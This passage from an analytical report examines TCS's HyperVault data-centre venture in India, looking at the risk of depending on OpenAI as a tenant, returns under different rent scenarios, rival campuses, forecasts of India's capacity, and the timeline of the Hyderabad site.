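OpenAI's annualised revenue is also higher than its actual revenue. Landymore explains that the annualised figure combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent activity. Huxiu puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI took in about $10 billion. Landymore reports that OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was $13.5 billion. If both figures are for the third quarter, OpenAI had costs of about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue.

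Investors have to cover the difference, and they have become more reluctant. Huxiu reports the following figures:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026 | $45 billion, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year |
| Cash it expects to use in 2027 | $40 billion |
| Original target for its latest funding round | $30 billion |
| Reduced target | $20 billion |
| Raised by 6 November | about $11 billion |

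Even if OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, that will cover only half the cash it expects to use in 2027. It is preparing to go public in the first half of that year, which could raise much more. But it will still need new money within months, which is a risk for a landlord planning on ten or fifteen years of rent.

But the two flat months followed a quarter in which OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50%. OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, and its annualised advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, although that is only 6% of the total. A company with so many customers is unlikely to disappear. If it ran out of money, new owners or creditors would probably keep ChatGPT running, and it would still need data centres.

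The more realistic danger is that OpenAI survives but cuts back its building plans. Stargate was announced at $500 billion, which would pay for 8 to 10 GW at NVIDIA's figure for the cost per gigawatt. HyperVault's 100 MW is about 1% of that, so OpenAI could drop it and hardly change the programme. Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running by late 2025, which shows that OpenAI and its partners can get a large site working but doesn't guarantee the Indian one. Belonging to Stargate also gives HyperVault's lenders no claim on the $500 billion.

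Timing makes this worse for HyperVault, which spends most of its money during construction, before OpenAI has installed its computers. A company short of cash usually cuts projects on which it has spent little, and until the computers arrive, OpenAI can leave by paying whatever penalty is in the contract. Once it has installed $2 billion of hardware, leaving would be slow and expensive, and the rent would be small compared with the value of the machines. If the building opens around 2028, the riskiest period will include 2027, when OpenAI needs to raise the most money.

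The exit terms are therefore the most important missing part of the contract. A large deposit, or a duty to pay several years' rent on cancellation, would protect HyperVault far better than a promise to discuss a lease once the building was ready, which would give it almost no protection.

### What HyperVault could let again

If OpenAI left, HyperVault would keep the land, the grid connection, the building and the cooling plant. OpenAI would own the chips and could remove them, sell them or hand them to the next tenant.

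The building would suit another AI company or a hyperscaler. Subramanian said in April that demand was concentrating on 100 to 200 MW per customer, so a single new tenant could take the whole building. Ordinary companies would be poor substitutes, since HyperVault would need dozens of them. If OpenAI asked for an unusual layout or cooling system, the next tenant might also want changes before paying full rent.

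The table shows estimates of how much the internal rate of return (IRR) would fall if OpenAI left without paying a penalty. They use the same building as before, which costs ₹45 crore per MW, earns ₹10.8 crore per MW a year in rent and lasts 15 years. Its owners have not borrowed.

| Case | IRR |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stays for 15 years | 17.0% |
| Leaves after 10 years; 2 years empty, then the same rent | 15.2% |
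| Leaves after 5 years; 1 year empty, then the same rent | 15.1% |
| Leaves after 5 years; 2 years empty, then the same rent | 13.3% |
| Leaves after 5 years; 2 years empty, then 25% less rent | 10.7% |
| Leaves after 5 years; no new tenant | below zero |

HyperVault could survive OpenAI's departure if it found a new tenant within a year or two at a similar rent. A lower rent would do more lasting damage. If the rent fell by 25%, the return would drop below 11.5%, Anarock's figure for the cost of capital.

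Loans would add to the expense of an empty building. If HyperVault had borrowed 70% of the cost on the terms assumed earlier, running costs and loan payments on an empty 100 MW building would total about ₹620 crore ($70 million) a year. TCS and TPG could afford that for a couple of years, since they have promised HyperVault up to ₹18,000 crore, but several empty buildings at once would be much harder to afford.

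How easily TCS could find a replacement depends on why OpenAI left. If OpenAI had lost customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing power, and one of them might take the building. TCS already works closely with Anthropic and with Mistral, a French AI company, so it could approach either of them. But if OpenAI failed because customers and investors had lost interest in AI generally, every likely replacement would be cutting back too.

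Events in December 2026 suggest that the two cases would be hard to separate. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), quoting The Guardian, reports that OpenAI's missed targets led investors to sell technology shares more widely. Huxiu also describes pressure on NVIDIA and Oracle, two of OpenAI's backers. Falling share prices make money scarcer for younger AI companies, the closest substitutes for OpenAI, although a profitable hyperscaler could still rent a building.

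### The value of a famous tenant

OpenAI was still a very good first customer for a company that had never rented out a data centre. TCS had no buildings to show in February 2026, but other prospective tenants could now assume that a demanding buyer had looked at its plans and found them acceptable, or at least promising. If HyperVault delivers, it will be able to show later tenants a working site for dense AI hardware and refer them to a customer that can vouch for it.

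Having OpenAI as a customer may also help HyperVault with suppliers and officials. Equipment makers give more attention to a project with a known user, and state governments compete for such projects. A landlord in this position can reasonably accept a lower rent on its first building to win tenants for later ones.

Subramanian's account in April offers some support for this. She said that talks with hyperscalers and AI companies had moved "beyond early exploration", and Krithivasan spoke of "customer commitments" in the plural. But TCS did not announce a second tenant on the April or July call, and the September report on the Hyderabad campus does not name one. Large leases take a long time to negotiate, so this is no reason to think the effect is absent.

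The benefit with lenders is less certain. A bank cares about whether the tenant will keep paying for the whole life of the loan, so a profitable hyperscaler would be a better anchor tenant than OpenAI. Because of OpenAI's losses, a lender might offer a smaller loan, charge more, or ask TCS for a guarantee. A guarantee would undo much of the protection TCS gets from holding the business in a separate company.

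But HyperVault does not need a loan for the first phase. A 100 MW building would cost ₹4,500 crore to ₹5,900 crore, and TCS and TPG have agreed to provide up to three or four times that. They could pay for OpenAI's building themselves, let it run for a year or two, and then borrow against the rent it was already earning. This would lower their return at first but remove the risk of default during the period when OpenAI can most easily leave.

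For now, depending on OpenAI is a bigger risk for HyperVault than for TCS. OpenAI, which is loss-making, would provide all of HyperVault's rent but less than 1% of TCS's revenue. The dependence would matter more to TCS if OpenAI took up its option to expand to the full gigawatt. TCS would then have filled its data centres without having to find another customer, but about ₹40,000 crore of loans would depend on OpenAI's ability to pay. A second tenant taking 100 or 200 MW would make HyperVault more secure than letting the same extra capacity to OpenAI, even if the new tenant paid somewhat less rent.

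## Rival projects and the forecast of a shortage

OpenAI's contract left HyperVault with 900 MW of its planned gigawatt to lease. TCS had justified building that much by forecasting a shortage. It expected demand for data centre space in India to reach 10 to 12 GW within five to seven years, while companies had committed to build only 5 to 6 GW. Demand has since held up fairly well, especially from AI companies. But TCS's rivals saw the same opportunity, and their current plans would fill most or all of the gap if built.

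### How much space India has

Estimates of India's operating capacity in 2026 range from JLL's 1.6 GW for June, reported in IANS's *India’s data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026), to 1.9 GW in KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026). Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,789 MW in the seven largest markets, according to Prokerala's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026).

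India's data centre capacity is growing more slowly than TCS forecast. The property firm CBRE counted 130 MW of new capacity in the first half of 2026 and expected more than 200 MW in the second, according to Prokerala's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (2026). That would bring the total to 2 GW, about 20% more than a year earlier. To meet TCS's forecast of 31 October 2025, capacity would have to grow by 31% to 52% a year.

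Leasing has grown faster than building. Knight Frank's running total of colocation leases, which includes space that nobody has built yet, rose 28% in 2025 to 2.05 GW. Most of the newly leased space was for AI. Mangesh Sathe, TCS's strategy chief, had expected AI to take only 10% to 15% of India's capacity, so designing HyperVault mainly for AI looks like a better decision now than it did on TCS's own figures. (Most of the AI leases were in Mumbai, though, and HyperVault's announced campus is in Hyderabad.)

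The consultancies disagree about how much space is empty. JLL puts vacancy at a record low of 2.8%, or about 45 MW, while Cushman & Wakefield puts it at 14.9%, or about 270 MW. JLL attributes its low figure to landlords delivering buildings that tenants had already reserved, so JLL may count reserved space as full before the tenant moves in.

Very little of the planned space is under construction. At the end of 2025 Knight Frank counted 322 MW being built and 8.3 GW in the pipeline, about 26 times as much. Part of that pipeline has power and planning permits, while the rest has land but still lacks permits or power. In Mumbai, most of the pipeline is at this earlier stage. Cushman & Wakefield, which counts more cautiously, found 509 MW under construction in mid-2026 and another 3,351 MW planned by 2030.

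### The main rivals

The table lists the largest plans, mostly from Knight Frank. The costs are not comparable, because some include computers and HyperVault's does not.

| Builder | Plan | Announced cost | Known user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaniConneX, with Google | Gigawatt-scale campus in Visakhapatnam, 2026–2030 | $15 billion | Google |
| Reliance | About 1 GW in Jamnagar, possibly more later | $20–30 billion (estimate) | Meta (168 MW) and Reliance itself |
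| Digital Connexion | About 1 GW in Visakhapatnam by 2030 | $11 billion | None named |
| Microsoft | Its own data centres across India by 2029 | $17.5 billion | Microsoft |
| NTT | 400 MW across India | $1.5 billion by 2027 | None named |
| HyperVault | Up to 1 GW | $6.5 billion | OpenAI (100 MW) |

Google announced its Visakhapatnam campus days after TCS announced HyperVault. Google's main partner in the project is AdaniConneX, a joint venture between the Adani Group and the American data centre company EdgeConneX. AdaniConneX plans to expand from 2 GW to 5 GW across India. The telecoms operator Bharti Airtel is also a partner, and its subsidiary Nxtra already rents out data centre space.

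Reliance, an energy and telecoms conglomerate, is probably HyperVault's closest competitor. In June 2026 it agreed to build a 168 MW data centre in Jamnagar, on the west coast, and lease it to Meta, the owner of Facebook. In a joint statement quoted in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), the companies promise delivery within two years and say the deal includes an option to expand. Constantin (2026), in *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance*, links such deals to hyperscalers' search for cheaper power and land. Meta's lease is two-thirds larger than OpenAI's and has a delivery date, which OpenAI's does not.

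Reliance is also building for itself. Akash Ambani told its shareholders that the first 120 MW in Jamnagar would be running by the end of 2026, according to Business Today's *Reliance Intelligence is building a sovereign AI backbone in Jamnagar* (2026). If Reliance keeps to that date, it will have a working AI site more than a year before HyperVault does. Reliance is a partner in Digital Connexion too, with the investment firm Brookfield and the American data-centre landlord Digital Realty.

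Amazon and Microsoft are strongest in Hyderabad, HyperVault's city. Amazon runs three groups of data centres there and has 46% of the city's operating capacity. In December 2025 it said it would invest $35 billion in India by 2030, though that sum covers its shopping business as well as its cloud. Microsoft planned to open a new cloud region in Hyderabad in 2026.

Established colocation companies have smaller plans but can show customers data centres already in operation. NTT, a Japanese company, has 28% of the capacity in Bengaluru, and Singapore's STT GDC has 65% in Pune. Yotta, an Indian operator, has also moved into chips and plans to install more than 20,000 NVIDIA processors near Delhi.

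### Which customers are left

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all have other places to put their computers in India, but they could still rent from HyperVault. Sathe argued in October 2025 that hyperscalers everywhere split their capacity between their own buildings and rented ones, and JLL's figures support this. JLL expects about 4.4 GW of new capacity by 2029, of which hyperscalers would build 1.4 GW for themselves, leaving about 3 GW for landlords. HyperVault would need 30% of that to let its remaining 900 MW in the same period.

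AI companies without large Indian sites of their own are better prospects. TCS already works with Anthropic and Mistral, and OpenAI could expand. Oracle is another possibility, since it rents its space in Hyderabad, but it plans to build there.

HyperVault could fill its remaining 900 MW with six more leases the size of Meta's, or nine the size of OpenAI's. But only about that many companies could sign a lease that large, and Reliance and Adani will be talking to all of them.

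### Recalculating the shortage

IANS's *India’s data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026) reports that the rating agency Crisil expects 7.5 GW of installed capacity by March 2030, of which about 6 GW is yet to be added. The figure covers only colocation, according to Makhana Mornings' *The power and customer risks behind India’s data-centre forecast* (2026).

If supply reaches the forecast 7.5 GW, TCS's demand figure of 10 to 12 GW implies a shortage of 2.5 to 4.5 GW. The 1.4 GW that hyperscalers are forecast to build for themselves would reduce that to between 1.1 and 3.1 GW, unless the 7.5 GW already includes some of it. With only the 5 to 6 GW of committed supply that TCS counted in October 2025, the shortage would be 4 to 7 GW.

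However, this calculation compares supply in March 2030 with demand that TCS expected between late 2030 and late 2032. TCS did not give a demand forecast for March 2030. If demand grows at a constant percentage rate from 1.5 GW in October 2025, it will reach about 5.0 GW by then on TCS's slowest forecast (10 GW in seven years) and 9.4 GW on its fastest (12 GW in five). The next table compares these figures with forecasts of supply for about the same date.

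| Supply estimate | Capacity | If demand is 5.0 GW | If demand is 9.4 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis Capital, an investment bank | 3 GW | 2.0 GW short | 6.4 GW short |
| CareEdge, a rating agency | 4 GW | 1.0 GW short | 5.4 GW short |
| Cushman & Wakefield | 5.6 GW | 0.6 GW too much | 3.8 GW short |
| JLL | 6 GW | 1.0 GW too much | 3.4 GW short |
| Crisil | 7.5 GW | 2.5 GW too much | 1.9 GW short |
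| Everything Knight Frank counts, if finished by then | 10.2 GW | 5.2 GW too much | 0.8 GW too much |

The Axis and CareEdge figures come from *India Data Centre Capacity May Cap at 3 GW by 2030* (ANI, 2026) and CareEdge Ratings' *India’s Data Centre Capacity to Grow 4x to ~4 GW by 2030* (2026). Some of the totals probably include HyperVault's own buildings. If so, the room left for HyperVault is up to 1 GW larger than the table suggests.

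Signed contracts make the slower demand forecast believable. Crisil finds that tenants have committed to nearly half of the 6 GW of upcoming capacity. Together with the space they already use, that comes to about 4.3 GW, not far below the forecast 5.0 GW, and they have more than three years left to sign for the rest. The faster forecast would need more than twice what tenants have signed for so far. Some forecasts are more optimistic, such as the 12 GW by 2030 in IANS's *India's data centre capacity likely to surge 40 pc annually* (2026), but that figure is for capacity, which may not all be used.

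TCS's demand forecast has held up better than its forecast of a shortage, because its figure for committed supply went out of date within months. Just before TCS announced its plan, ICRA's *Data Centres* put builders' pipeline at 3.0 to 3.5 GW over seven to ten years. By the end of 2025, Knight Frank's count was 8.3 GW. Sathe had said there would be significant headroom even after adding up every announced plan. On Knight Frank's count, the headroom would be at most 1.8 GW when demand reached 12 GW, and there would be none if demand stopped at 10 GW.

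A shortage is still quite likely, mainly because builders tend to finish late. But HyperVault can profit from a shortage caused by delays only if it finishes on time.

### What too much space would do to rents

A landlord with an empty building has already spent the construction money, so any rent above running costs is better than none. On the earlier estimates for HyperVault, running costs are about ₹2 crore per MW a year. A landlord that had borrowed 70% of the cost would need about ₹6.3 crore to meet its loan payments, far below the ₹10.8 crore that gives HyperVault a return of 17%. A few landlords desperate for tenants could therefore push rents down sharply.

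| Rent compared with ₹10.8 crore per MW | HyperVault's IRR |
|---|---|
| Same | 17.0% |
| 10% lower | 14.3% |
| 20% lower | 11.6% |
| 30% lower | 8.6% |

The building is the same as in the earlier tables, fully let and without loans. A 20% fall in rent would remove almost all the profit above Anarock's 11.5% cost of capital.

Rents in India are already 30% to 35% below those in comparable Asia-Pacific markets, according to Crisil, while construction is only about a fifth cheaper. If both figures refer to the same kind of building, an Indian landlord earns 13% to 19% less rent for every rupee spent on construction. Infrastructure Today's *Data Centres Set to Ride Next Digital Wave* reports an earlier Crisil forecast that operators with 75% to 80% of India's capacity would have combined revenue of nearly ₹20,000 crore in FY28. Crisil expected total capacity to be 2.3 to 2.5 GW that year, which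 implies revenue of roughly ₹10 crore to ₹11.6 crore per MW. That revenue may include charges for electricity, whereas HyperVault needs ₹10.8 crore per MW from rent alone.

Hyperscalers can also push rents down by building their own data centres or threatening to. W.Media's *Indian DC operators’ revenue to surge 20-22 percent annually till fiscal 2028* reports Crisil's view that such data centres could make colocation pricing more competitive.

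Long leases would protect HyperVault from some of this. New contracts in India run for 15 to 20 years, up from 10 to 12, according to Crisil. If OpenAI signed for that long at a fixed rent, a glut in 2030 would not affect OpenAI's building. The later phases would suffer, but HyperVault will not have built them without a tenant, so it would mostly lose growth and bargaining power. Builders who start without a tenant would suffer much more.

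New supply in Hyderabad is more of a threat to HyperVault than empty space in old buildings, few of which can cool AI racks. Facilities of more than 50 MW make up 93.3% of the city's pipeline, according to Hindustan Times' *Mumbai, Hyderabad lead India's shift towards larger data centres* (2026), and these are the most likely to compete for HyperVault's tenants. Colocation customers in Hyderabad took up only 19.2 MW in 2024, a record, so HyperVault can't fill a gigawatt from local demand and will have to attract tenants who could go anywhere in India.

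### Grid connections, generators, water and chips

Deepesh Nanda, who runs HyperVault, had praised India's grid, and he was right about the amount of electricity. Crisil (2026) expects India to add 50 to 55 GW of renewable capacity a year. That is many times what new data centres will need, even allowing for the hours when solar and wind produce little.

Getting power to the site is harder. Knight Frank reports that India completed 8,830 km of new transmission lines in FY25, against a target of 15,253 km, and by December it had completed less than half of its FY26 target. Axis Capital estimates the wait for a power connection at about 18 months, as long as Nanda allowed for an entire phase. Developers may also need up to 30 permits.

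HyperVault chose Hyderabad, where data centres are likely to strain the power supply less than in Mumbai or Visakhapatnam. Crisil calculates that by 2030 data centre capacity will equal about 20% of Hyderabad's current peak power demand, compared with 60% of Mumbai's and 80% of Visakhapatnam's. Google's and Digital Connexion's campuses are in Visakhapatnam, so they are more likely than HyperVault's to need major new power lines.

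A shortage of backup generators could delay both HyperVault and its rivals. Only three global brands supply the large diesel generators that data centres use, according to Axis Capital, and buyers had booked their output two years ahead by August 2026. To open a building in March 2028, HyperVault would have had to order its generators by early 2026 or find a supplier with a spare production slot.

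Electricity prices help Indian landlords compete with those abroad but give them little advantage over each other. State policies matter more in competition among Indian landlords. Maharashtra, for example, exempts data centres from electricity duty and subsidises their tariffs, and Uttar Pradesh subsidises land and power around Noida.

Water is scarce in much of the country. Knight Frank says operators face growing pressure to use treated wastewater or air-cooled chillers, though the chillers need more electricity. Reliance will cool Meta's building with desalinated seawater, an option that inland Hyderabad lacks. HyperVault's liquid cooling can reuse the fluid that touches the chips, so its water use will depend mainly on whether it evaporates water to release the heat outdoors.

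Almost all the advanced chips come from American companies, and the US government could restrict their export. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have capped India's imports, but it withdrew the rule that May, before it took effect. HyperVault does not own the chips, so it would not lose money on them, but a tenant that couldn't get chips would have no use for the building, and few would sign a lease while the supply was in doubt. JLL expects IT equipment to account for $88 billion of the $110 billion that India's data centres will need by 2029, so a new restriction would stop most of the investment.

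### The tax holiday for foreign cloud companies

In India's budget of 1 February 2026, the Ministry of Finance (2026) proposed to exempt foreign cloud companies that serve the world from Indian data centres from tax on their income from customers abroad until 2047. These companies had risked a claim that the servers gave them a taxable presence in India, which would have let India tax part of their foreign income. That risk was one reason to keep their computers elsewhere.

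To qualify for the exemption, the company must use specified Indian data centres and sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller (KPMG, 2026). Income from those customers stays taxable under the ordinary rules, according to Vikaspedia's *Budget 2026–27 sets the stage for India as a global hub*.

The budget also helps companies that build their own data centres. If a foreign company's Indian subsidiary runs its data centre, the tax department may dispute the price the subsidiary charges its parent. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026), the budget proposed a "safe harbour" of 15% on cost, a profit margin that tax officials will generally accept without a detailed audit. A subsidiary that spends ₹100 crore would charge its parent ₹115 crore and pay tax on the ₹15 crore difference.

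JLL credits the tax holiday with attracting more than $50 billion of foreign commitments, which looks too high. CBRE counted $38 billion of commitments from all investors in the first half of 2026, and Google and Microsoft had announced their combined $32.5 billion before the budget. JLL's total probably includes some projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

HyperVault is an Indian company with a data centre in India, so its tenants could qualify for the tax holiday if the government specifies its site. The benefit to OpenAI may be small at first, because most of its stated reasons for renting in India concern Indian users, and the holiday does not cover income from them. The benefit would be larger if OpenAI served other countries from Hyderabad, which would also give it a reason to take more than 100 MW. Reliance and AdaniConneX can offer their tenants the same tax treatment.

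### TCS's advantages compared with its rivals'

TCS said it would win tenants through its client relationships, the Tata Group's experience in power and construction, and its ability to supply everything from the building to the software. It does have most of these advantages, but its largest rivals have similar ones.

Meta invested $5.7 billion in Reliance's telecoms business, Jio Platforms, in 2020, six years before it rented a data centre from Reliance. That supports TCS's view that existing relationships help win leases, but Reliance's relationship with Meta was much closer than one based on a software contract. TCS's relationships look more useful for winning leases from AI companies, which need help selling to large businesses. OpenAI's lease is the best evidence for this, although Tata's purchases from OpenAI may have helped win it.

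Tata has no advantage in power over Adani, which generates electricity and owns transmission lines, or Reliance, which plans to run Jamnagar on its own renewable energy. Other Tata companies also have to bid against outsiders for HyperVault's work. When an investor asked in October 2025 why TCS should compete with telecoms companies that had more to spend, Sathe answered that the market was growing several times over and no single company could dominate it. That is a good argument that HyperVault can find a place in the market, but it doesn't show that HyperVault can charge more than its rivals.

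HyperVault does not appear to build more cheaply either. JLL's forecast implies a cost of about $5.0 million per MW for buildings, power and cooling, Crisil's implies about ₹50 crore (roughly $5.6 million), and Cushman & Wakefield's implies $7.7 million. HyperVault's Hyderabad budget of up to ₹70 crore per MW is near the top of that range.

TCS's most distinctive advantage is its range of services. Reliance can also provide much of the technical work tenants need, and has promised to run Meta's site from design to daily operation. But Reliance has no IT services business on the scale of TCS's, which has long-standing clients among the world's banks and retailers. An AI company that wants to sell to those clients has a reason to work with TCS, though it could sign a sales partnership with TCS and still rent its data centre from Reliance.

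## 2026: equipment partners and the Hyderabad campus

HyperVault spent 2026 finding the rack design, equipment suppliers and land it needed before it could build. It reached an agreement with the chip designer AMD in February, in the same week as OpenAI's contract, and by April it had a list of suppliers. In September it announced the site in Hyderabad.

### AMD's racks

On 16 February, AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in AI chips, announced that it and HyperVault would jointly develop a rack-scale design based on AMD's Helios platform (AMD, 2026). In a rack-scale system, the manufacturer designs the whole cabinet as one machine instead of selling chips for others to assemble. Helios combines AMD's MI455X graphics processors, which do the AI calculations, with its general-purpose processors, network cards and software.

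The two companies will also offer hyperscalers and AI companies a blueprint for data centres of up to 200 MW, the size of HyperVault's largest planned phase. At 240 kW per rack, the average Deepesh Nanda gave in 2025, a 200 MW data centre would hold about 830 racks. The choice of rack determines much of the building's design, including how much weight the floors must carry and where the pipes and power feeds go. With a finished blueprint, HyperVault could start construction sooner and assure a tenant that AMD's machines would fit. However, NVIDIA sells most of the world's AI chips, and a building designed for AMD's racks might need changes to take NVIDIA's.

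In the summary at the top of its announcement, AMD went further and promised Indian companies access to "a new 200MW deployment" of Helios, which would require someone to buy and install the machines. At Bernstein's prices for NVIDIA hardware, filling 200 MW would cost about $4 billion, twice the equity that TCS and TPG have agreed to put into HyperVault. AMD's racks may be cheaper, but probably not by enough for HyperVault to afford them without new funding. The rest of the announcement describes only the design and the blueprint, and AMD named no buyer, order or delivery date.

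The agreement moves HyperVault only slightly towards active infrastructure, because the company is helping to design the computers but has not committed to owning any. Under the October 2025 plan, the tenant buys the chips, and nothing AMD or TCS announced changes that.

The promise to Indian companies is the best hint that TCS wants to go further. An Indian bank would rent computing time on Helios racks rather than lease a data hall and fill it with them. The provider could be a hyperscaler, an AI company or TCS's own SovereignSecure cloud.

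OpenAI is another possible buyer. In October 2025 it agreed to install 6 GW of AMD's processors over several years, so it will need buildings that can hold them. But it also uses NVIDIA's chips, and neither AMD nor TCS has linked the Helios agreement to OpenAI's 100 MW.

### ABB and the other suppliers

TCS also signed a memorandum of understanding with ABB, a Swiss engineering group that makes switchgear and backup power systems. Such a memorandum records the parties' intentions but usually does not bind them. TCS said on the April results call that the memorandum covers data centres, IT systems and industrial AI. TCS did not announce an order for equipment.

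On that call, Aarthi Subramanian, the chief operating officer, listed ABB, GE, Honeywell, Siemens and three sister companies (Tata Power, Tata Projects and Tata Communications) as suppliers. Together they cover construction, power, cooling, controls, networks and security. She said HyperVault had "aligned" these partners, which does not necessarily mean they had signed contracts. She did not say who would supply the backup generators, for which Axis Capital reported a two-year queue.

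Some of the suppliers are also TCS customers, and buying from them may be helping TCS sell services. In July TCS announced a new multimillion-dollar network contract with ABB, which chief executive K. Krithivasan called "completely net new". It could be one of the two very large services deals that he credited to HyperVault's partnerships, although "multi-million-dollar" suggests a smaller contract. If ABB was one of them, TCS's planned spending on data centres has brought in services work before any tenant has moved in.

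### What TCS told investors during the year

In October 2025 management expected the first revenue in 18 to 24 months, or between April and October 2027. It did not repeat or revise that estimate on the April or July call.

In April Krithivasan said HyperVault had made "significant progress" towards 1 GW and mentioned customer commitments, partner agreements and "land parcel finalizations". He did not give the location or price of the land. Neither he nor Samir Seksaria, the finance chief, said how much HyperVault had spent or when construction would start. Analysts didn't ask, and their questions were mostly about growth, margins, pay rises and the effect of AI on prices.

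In July, the two services deals were the only HyperVault news. TCS gave no update on land, construction, spending or first revenue, and again no analyst asked for one.

TCS's cash position is little help in judging progress. Its invested funds were $5.3 billion at the end of both March and June. A 100 MW building costing ₹4,500 crore to ₹7,000 crore would use about ₹750 crore to ₹1,170 crore ($80 million to $125 million) a quarter over 18 months, and TPG and lenders would pay part of that. Construction could start without visibly changing the balance, which TCS rounds to the nearest $100 million.

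TCS reported its next results on 8 October 2026, a month after it announced the campus. *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) puts the quarter's net profit at ₹13,884 crore. If the $3 billion is an annualised figure like the earlier ones, the increase in AI revenue since June was more than three times the yearly rent that OpenAI's building might bring in. It is unclear whether management gave a new date that day for HyperVault's first revenue.

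### What HyperVault has secured in Hyderabad

On 5 September 2026, TCS announced that HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 GW. HyperVault will build it in phases, "in line with customer demand and technology requirements", for AI companies and hyperscalers. TCS expects HyperVault and its partners to invest up to ₹70,000 crore to build and manage the campus. TCS did not name the partners, a tenant or a completion date.

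The project began with a conversation in Davos in January between A. Revanth Reddy, chief minister of Telangana, and N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons. The state government says it beat five other states for the project, according to *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana for Rs 70,000 crore AI data centre* (Times of Oman, 2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI. The state expects about 7,000 direct and indirect jobs, or one for every ₹10 crore of investment.

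Reddy also wanted the campus for the sake of Bharat Future City, a new city that the state is planning south of Hyderabad. *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad* (Hart, 2026) places the campus there, and Reddy said the project would give the city a strong foundation. This gives the state a good reason to help HyperVault with permits. Because the city is still being planned, HyperVault will probably also depend on the state for roads, water pipes and power lines that an established industrial area would already have.

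The 264-acre site is fairly small for 1 GW. Anarock's ranges imply about 50 acres for 100 MW, and at that density the site would hold about 530 MW. HyperVault will use much denser racks than usual and can build upwards, so 1 GW may well fit. But substations, generators and cooling plant need space in proportion to the power they handle, however dense the racks are.

At Anarock's prices of ₹3 crore to ₹10 crore an acre, the land would cost ₹790 crore to ₹2,640 crore, or 1% to 4% of the budget. TCS did not say what HyperVault paid, or whether it had bought the land, leased it or received an allotment from the state. The head of the state's industrial land agency attended the meeting with TCS, which makes an allotment plausible.

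Press reports made the project sound more settled than TCS did. The Next Web's *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad* (2026), for example, treats the whole budget as a commitment, but TCS gave that figure only as an expected maximum. The table lists each part of the project with the firmest description from the companies or the state.

| Part of the project | What they announced | How firm it is |
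|---|---|---|
| Land | HyperVault has "secured" 264 acres | Probably firm, terms unpublished |
| State support | Memorandum of understanding | Statement of intent |
| Total investment | Up to ₹70,000 crore "expected" | No obligation |
| Equity from TCS and TPG | Agreement for up to ₹18,000 crore | A contract, with payments over several years |
| OpenAI's 100 MW | "Committed capacity" | Unclear without the lease |
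| AMD | Joint rack design and blueprint | No announced purchase |
| ABB | Memorandum of understanding | Statement of intent |

The ₹18,000 crore is the only large sum anyone has contracted to provide, and it covers about a quarter of the budget. HyperVault could stop after building one or two phases in Hyderabad without breaking any public promise. That is consistent with its policy of building only for signed customers, but it means "up to 1 GW" describes only what the site could hold.

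### OpenAI's building and the original gigawatt

OpenAI's 100 MW will probably be in Hyderabad, although TCS has not confirmed it. The best evidence is that an OpenAI executive, Uday Rudraraju, joined the September meeting between TCS and the Telangana government by video from the United States, according to Times of Oman. OpenAI would have had little reason to take part if its building were going to another state. OpenAI was also HyperVault's only announced customer, and Hyderabad was the only announced site.

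In April, Krithivasan referred to "land parcel finalizations", in the plural. The parcels may all belong to the Hyderabad site, since a developer often has to combine several plots to get 264 acres. Or HyperVault may have land in a second city and plan to put OpenAI there.

The gigawatt planned for Hyderabad is almost certainly part of HyperVault's original plan, not an addition to it. In April Krithivasan described HyperVault as working towards 1 GW, and in September TCS described it as building "toward capacity in excess of one gigawatt". A second gigawatt would have brought the total to about two, which TCS would have had every reason to advertise. TCS and TPG also announced no new money.

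The phrase "in excess of" suggests that the plan has grown slightly, perhaps to allow for a smaller site elsewhere. The location has changed more. In October 2025 TCS was looking at plots in five cities, but it now intends to put most or all of the capacity on one campus. Later buildings there can share substations, security and staff with the first. But HyperVault will depend heavily on one state government and one part of the grid, and the campus won't suit tenants that need to be in Mumbai, where most AI leasing has taken place.

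### When it might open

Hart reports that Reddy wants to inaugurate the campus on 2 June 2028, the anniversary of Telangana's formation, and gives that date for the full gigawatt. This can't be right if HyperVault builds in phases as customers sign. In 2025 Krithivasan expected the gigawatt to take about six years at a steady pace, which would mean late 2032 counting from September 2026. At most, the first building could be open by June 2028.

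TCS has not adopted the date, and Times of Oman does not include it in its report on the state's plans. It is best understood as a politician's target. Telangana's next state election is due by the end of 2028, so Reddy would benefit from an opening that June.

The target is ambitious but possible for one building:

| Basis for the estimate | Date for the first building |
|---|---|
| October 2025 promise of revenue in 18 to 24 months | April to October 2027 |
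| Nanda's 18 months from September 2026 | March 2028 |
| Reddy's target, as Hart reports it | 2 June 2028 |
| Anarock's 30 months from September 2026 | March 2029 |

The time needed to connect power may determine which estimate is closest. Anarock allows 12 to 24 months for a high-voltage supply. If HyperVault applied as soon as it announced the land, it would be connected between September 2027 and September 2028. A connection towards the end of that period would miss Reddy's date.

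If OpenAI's building is in Hyderabad, HyperVault will finish it about five months later than originally promised, even if Nanda's schedule holds. HyperVault could still have kept the promise at a different site where the land was ready in April 2026, because an 18-month project there would finish in October 2027, at the end of the promised period.

This delay harms HyperVault less than the delays in the earlier tables because it came before construction, when HyperVault had little money tied up. A late start mainly gives OpenAI more time to change its mind. It also shortens the lead HyperVault hoped to have over later entrants.

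When TCS published its September plans, the land was the last milestone it had announced. TCS named no main contractor, power connection or start date for construction, and it is unclear whether work had begun by early December 2026. Even if 18 months is enough to build the campus, HyperVault would have had to start by 2 December to open on Reddy's date.

### Why a megawatt costs more than in 2025

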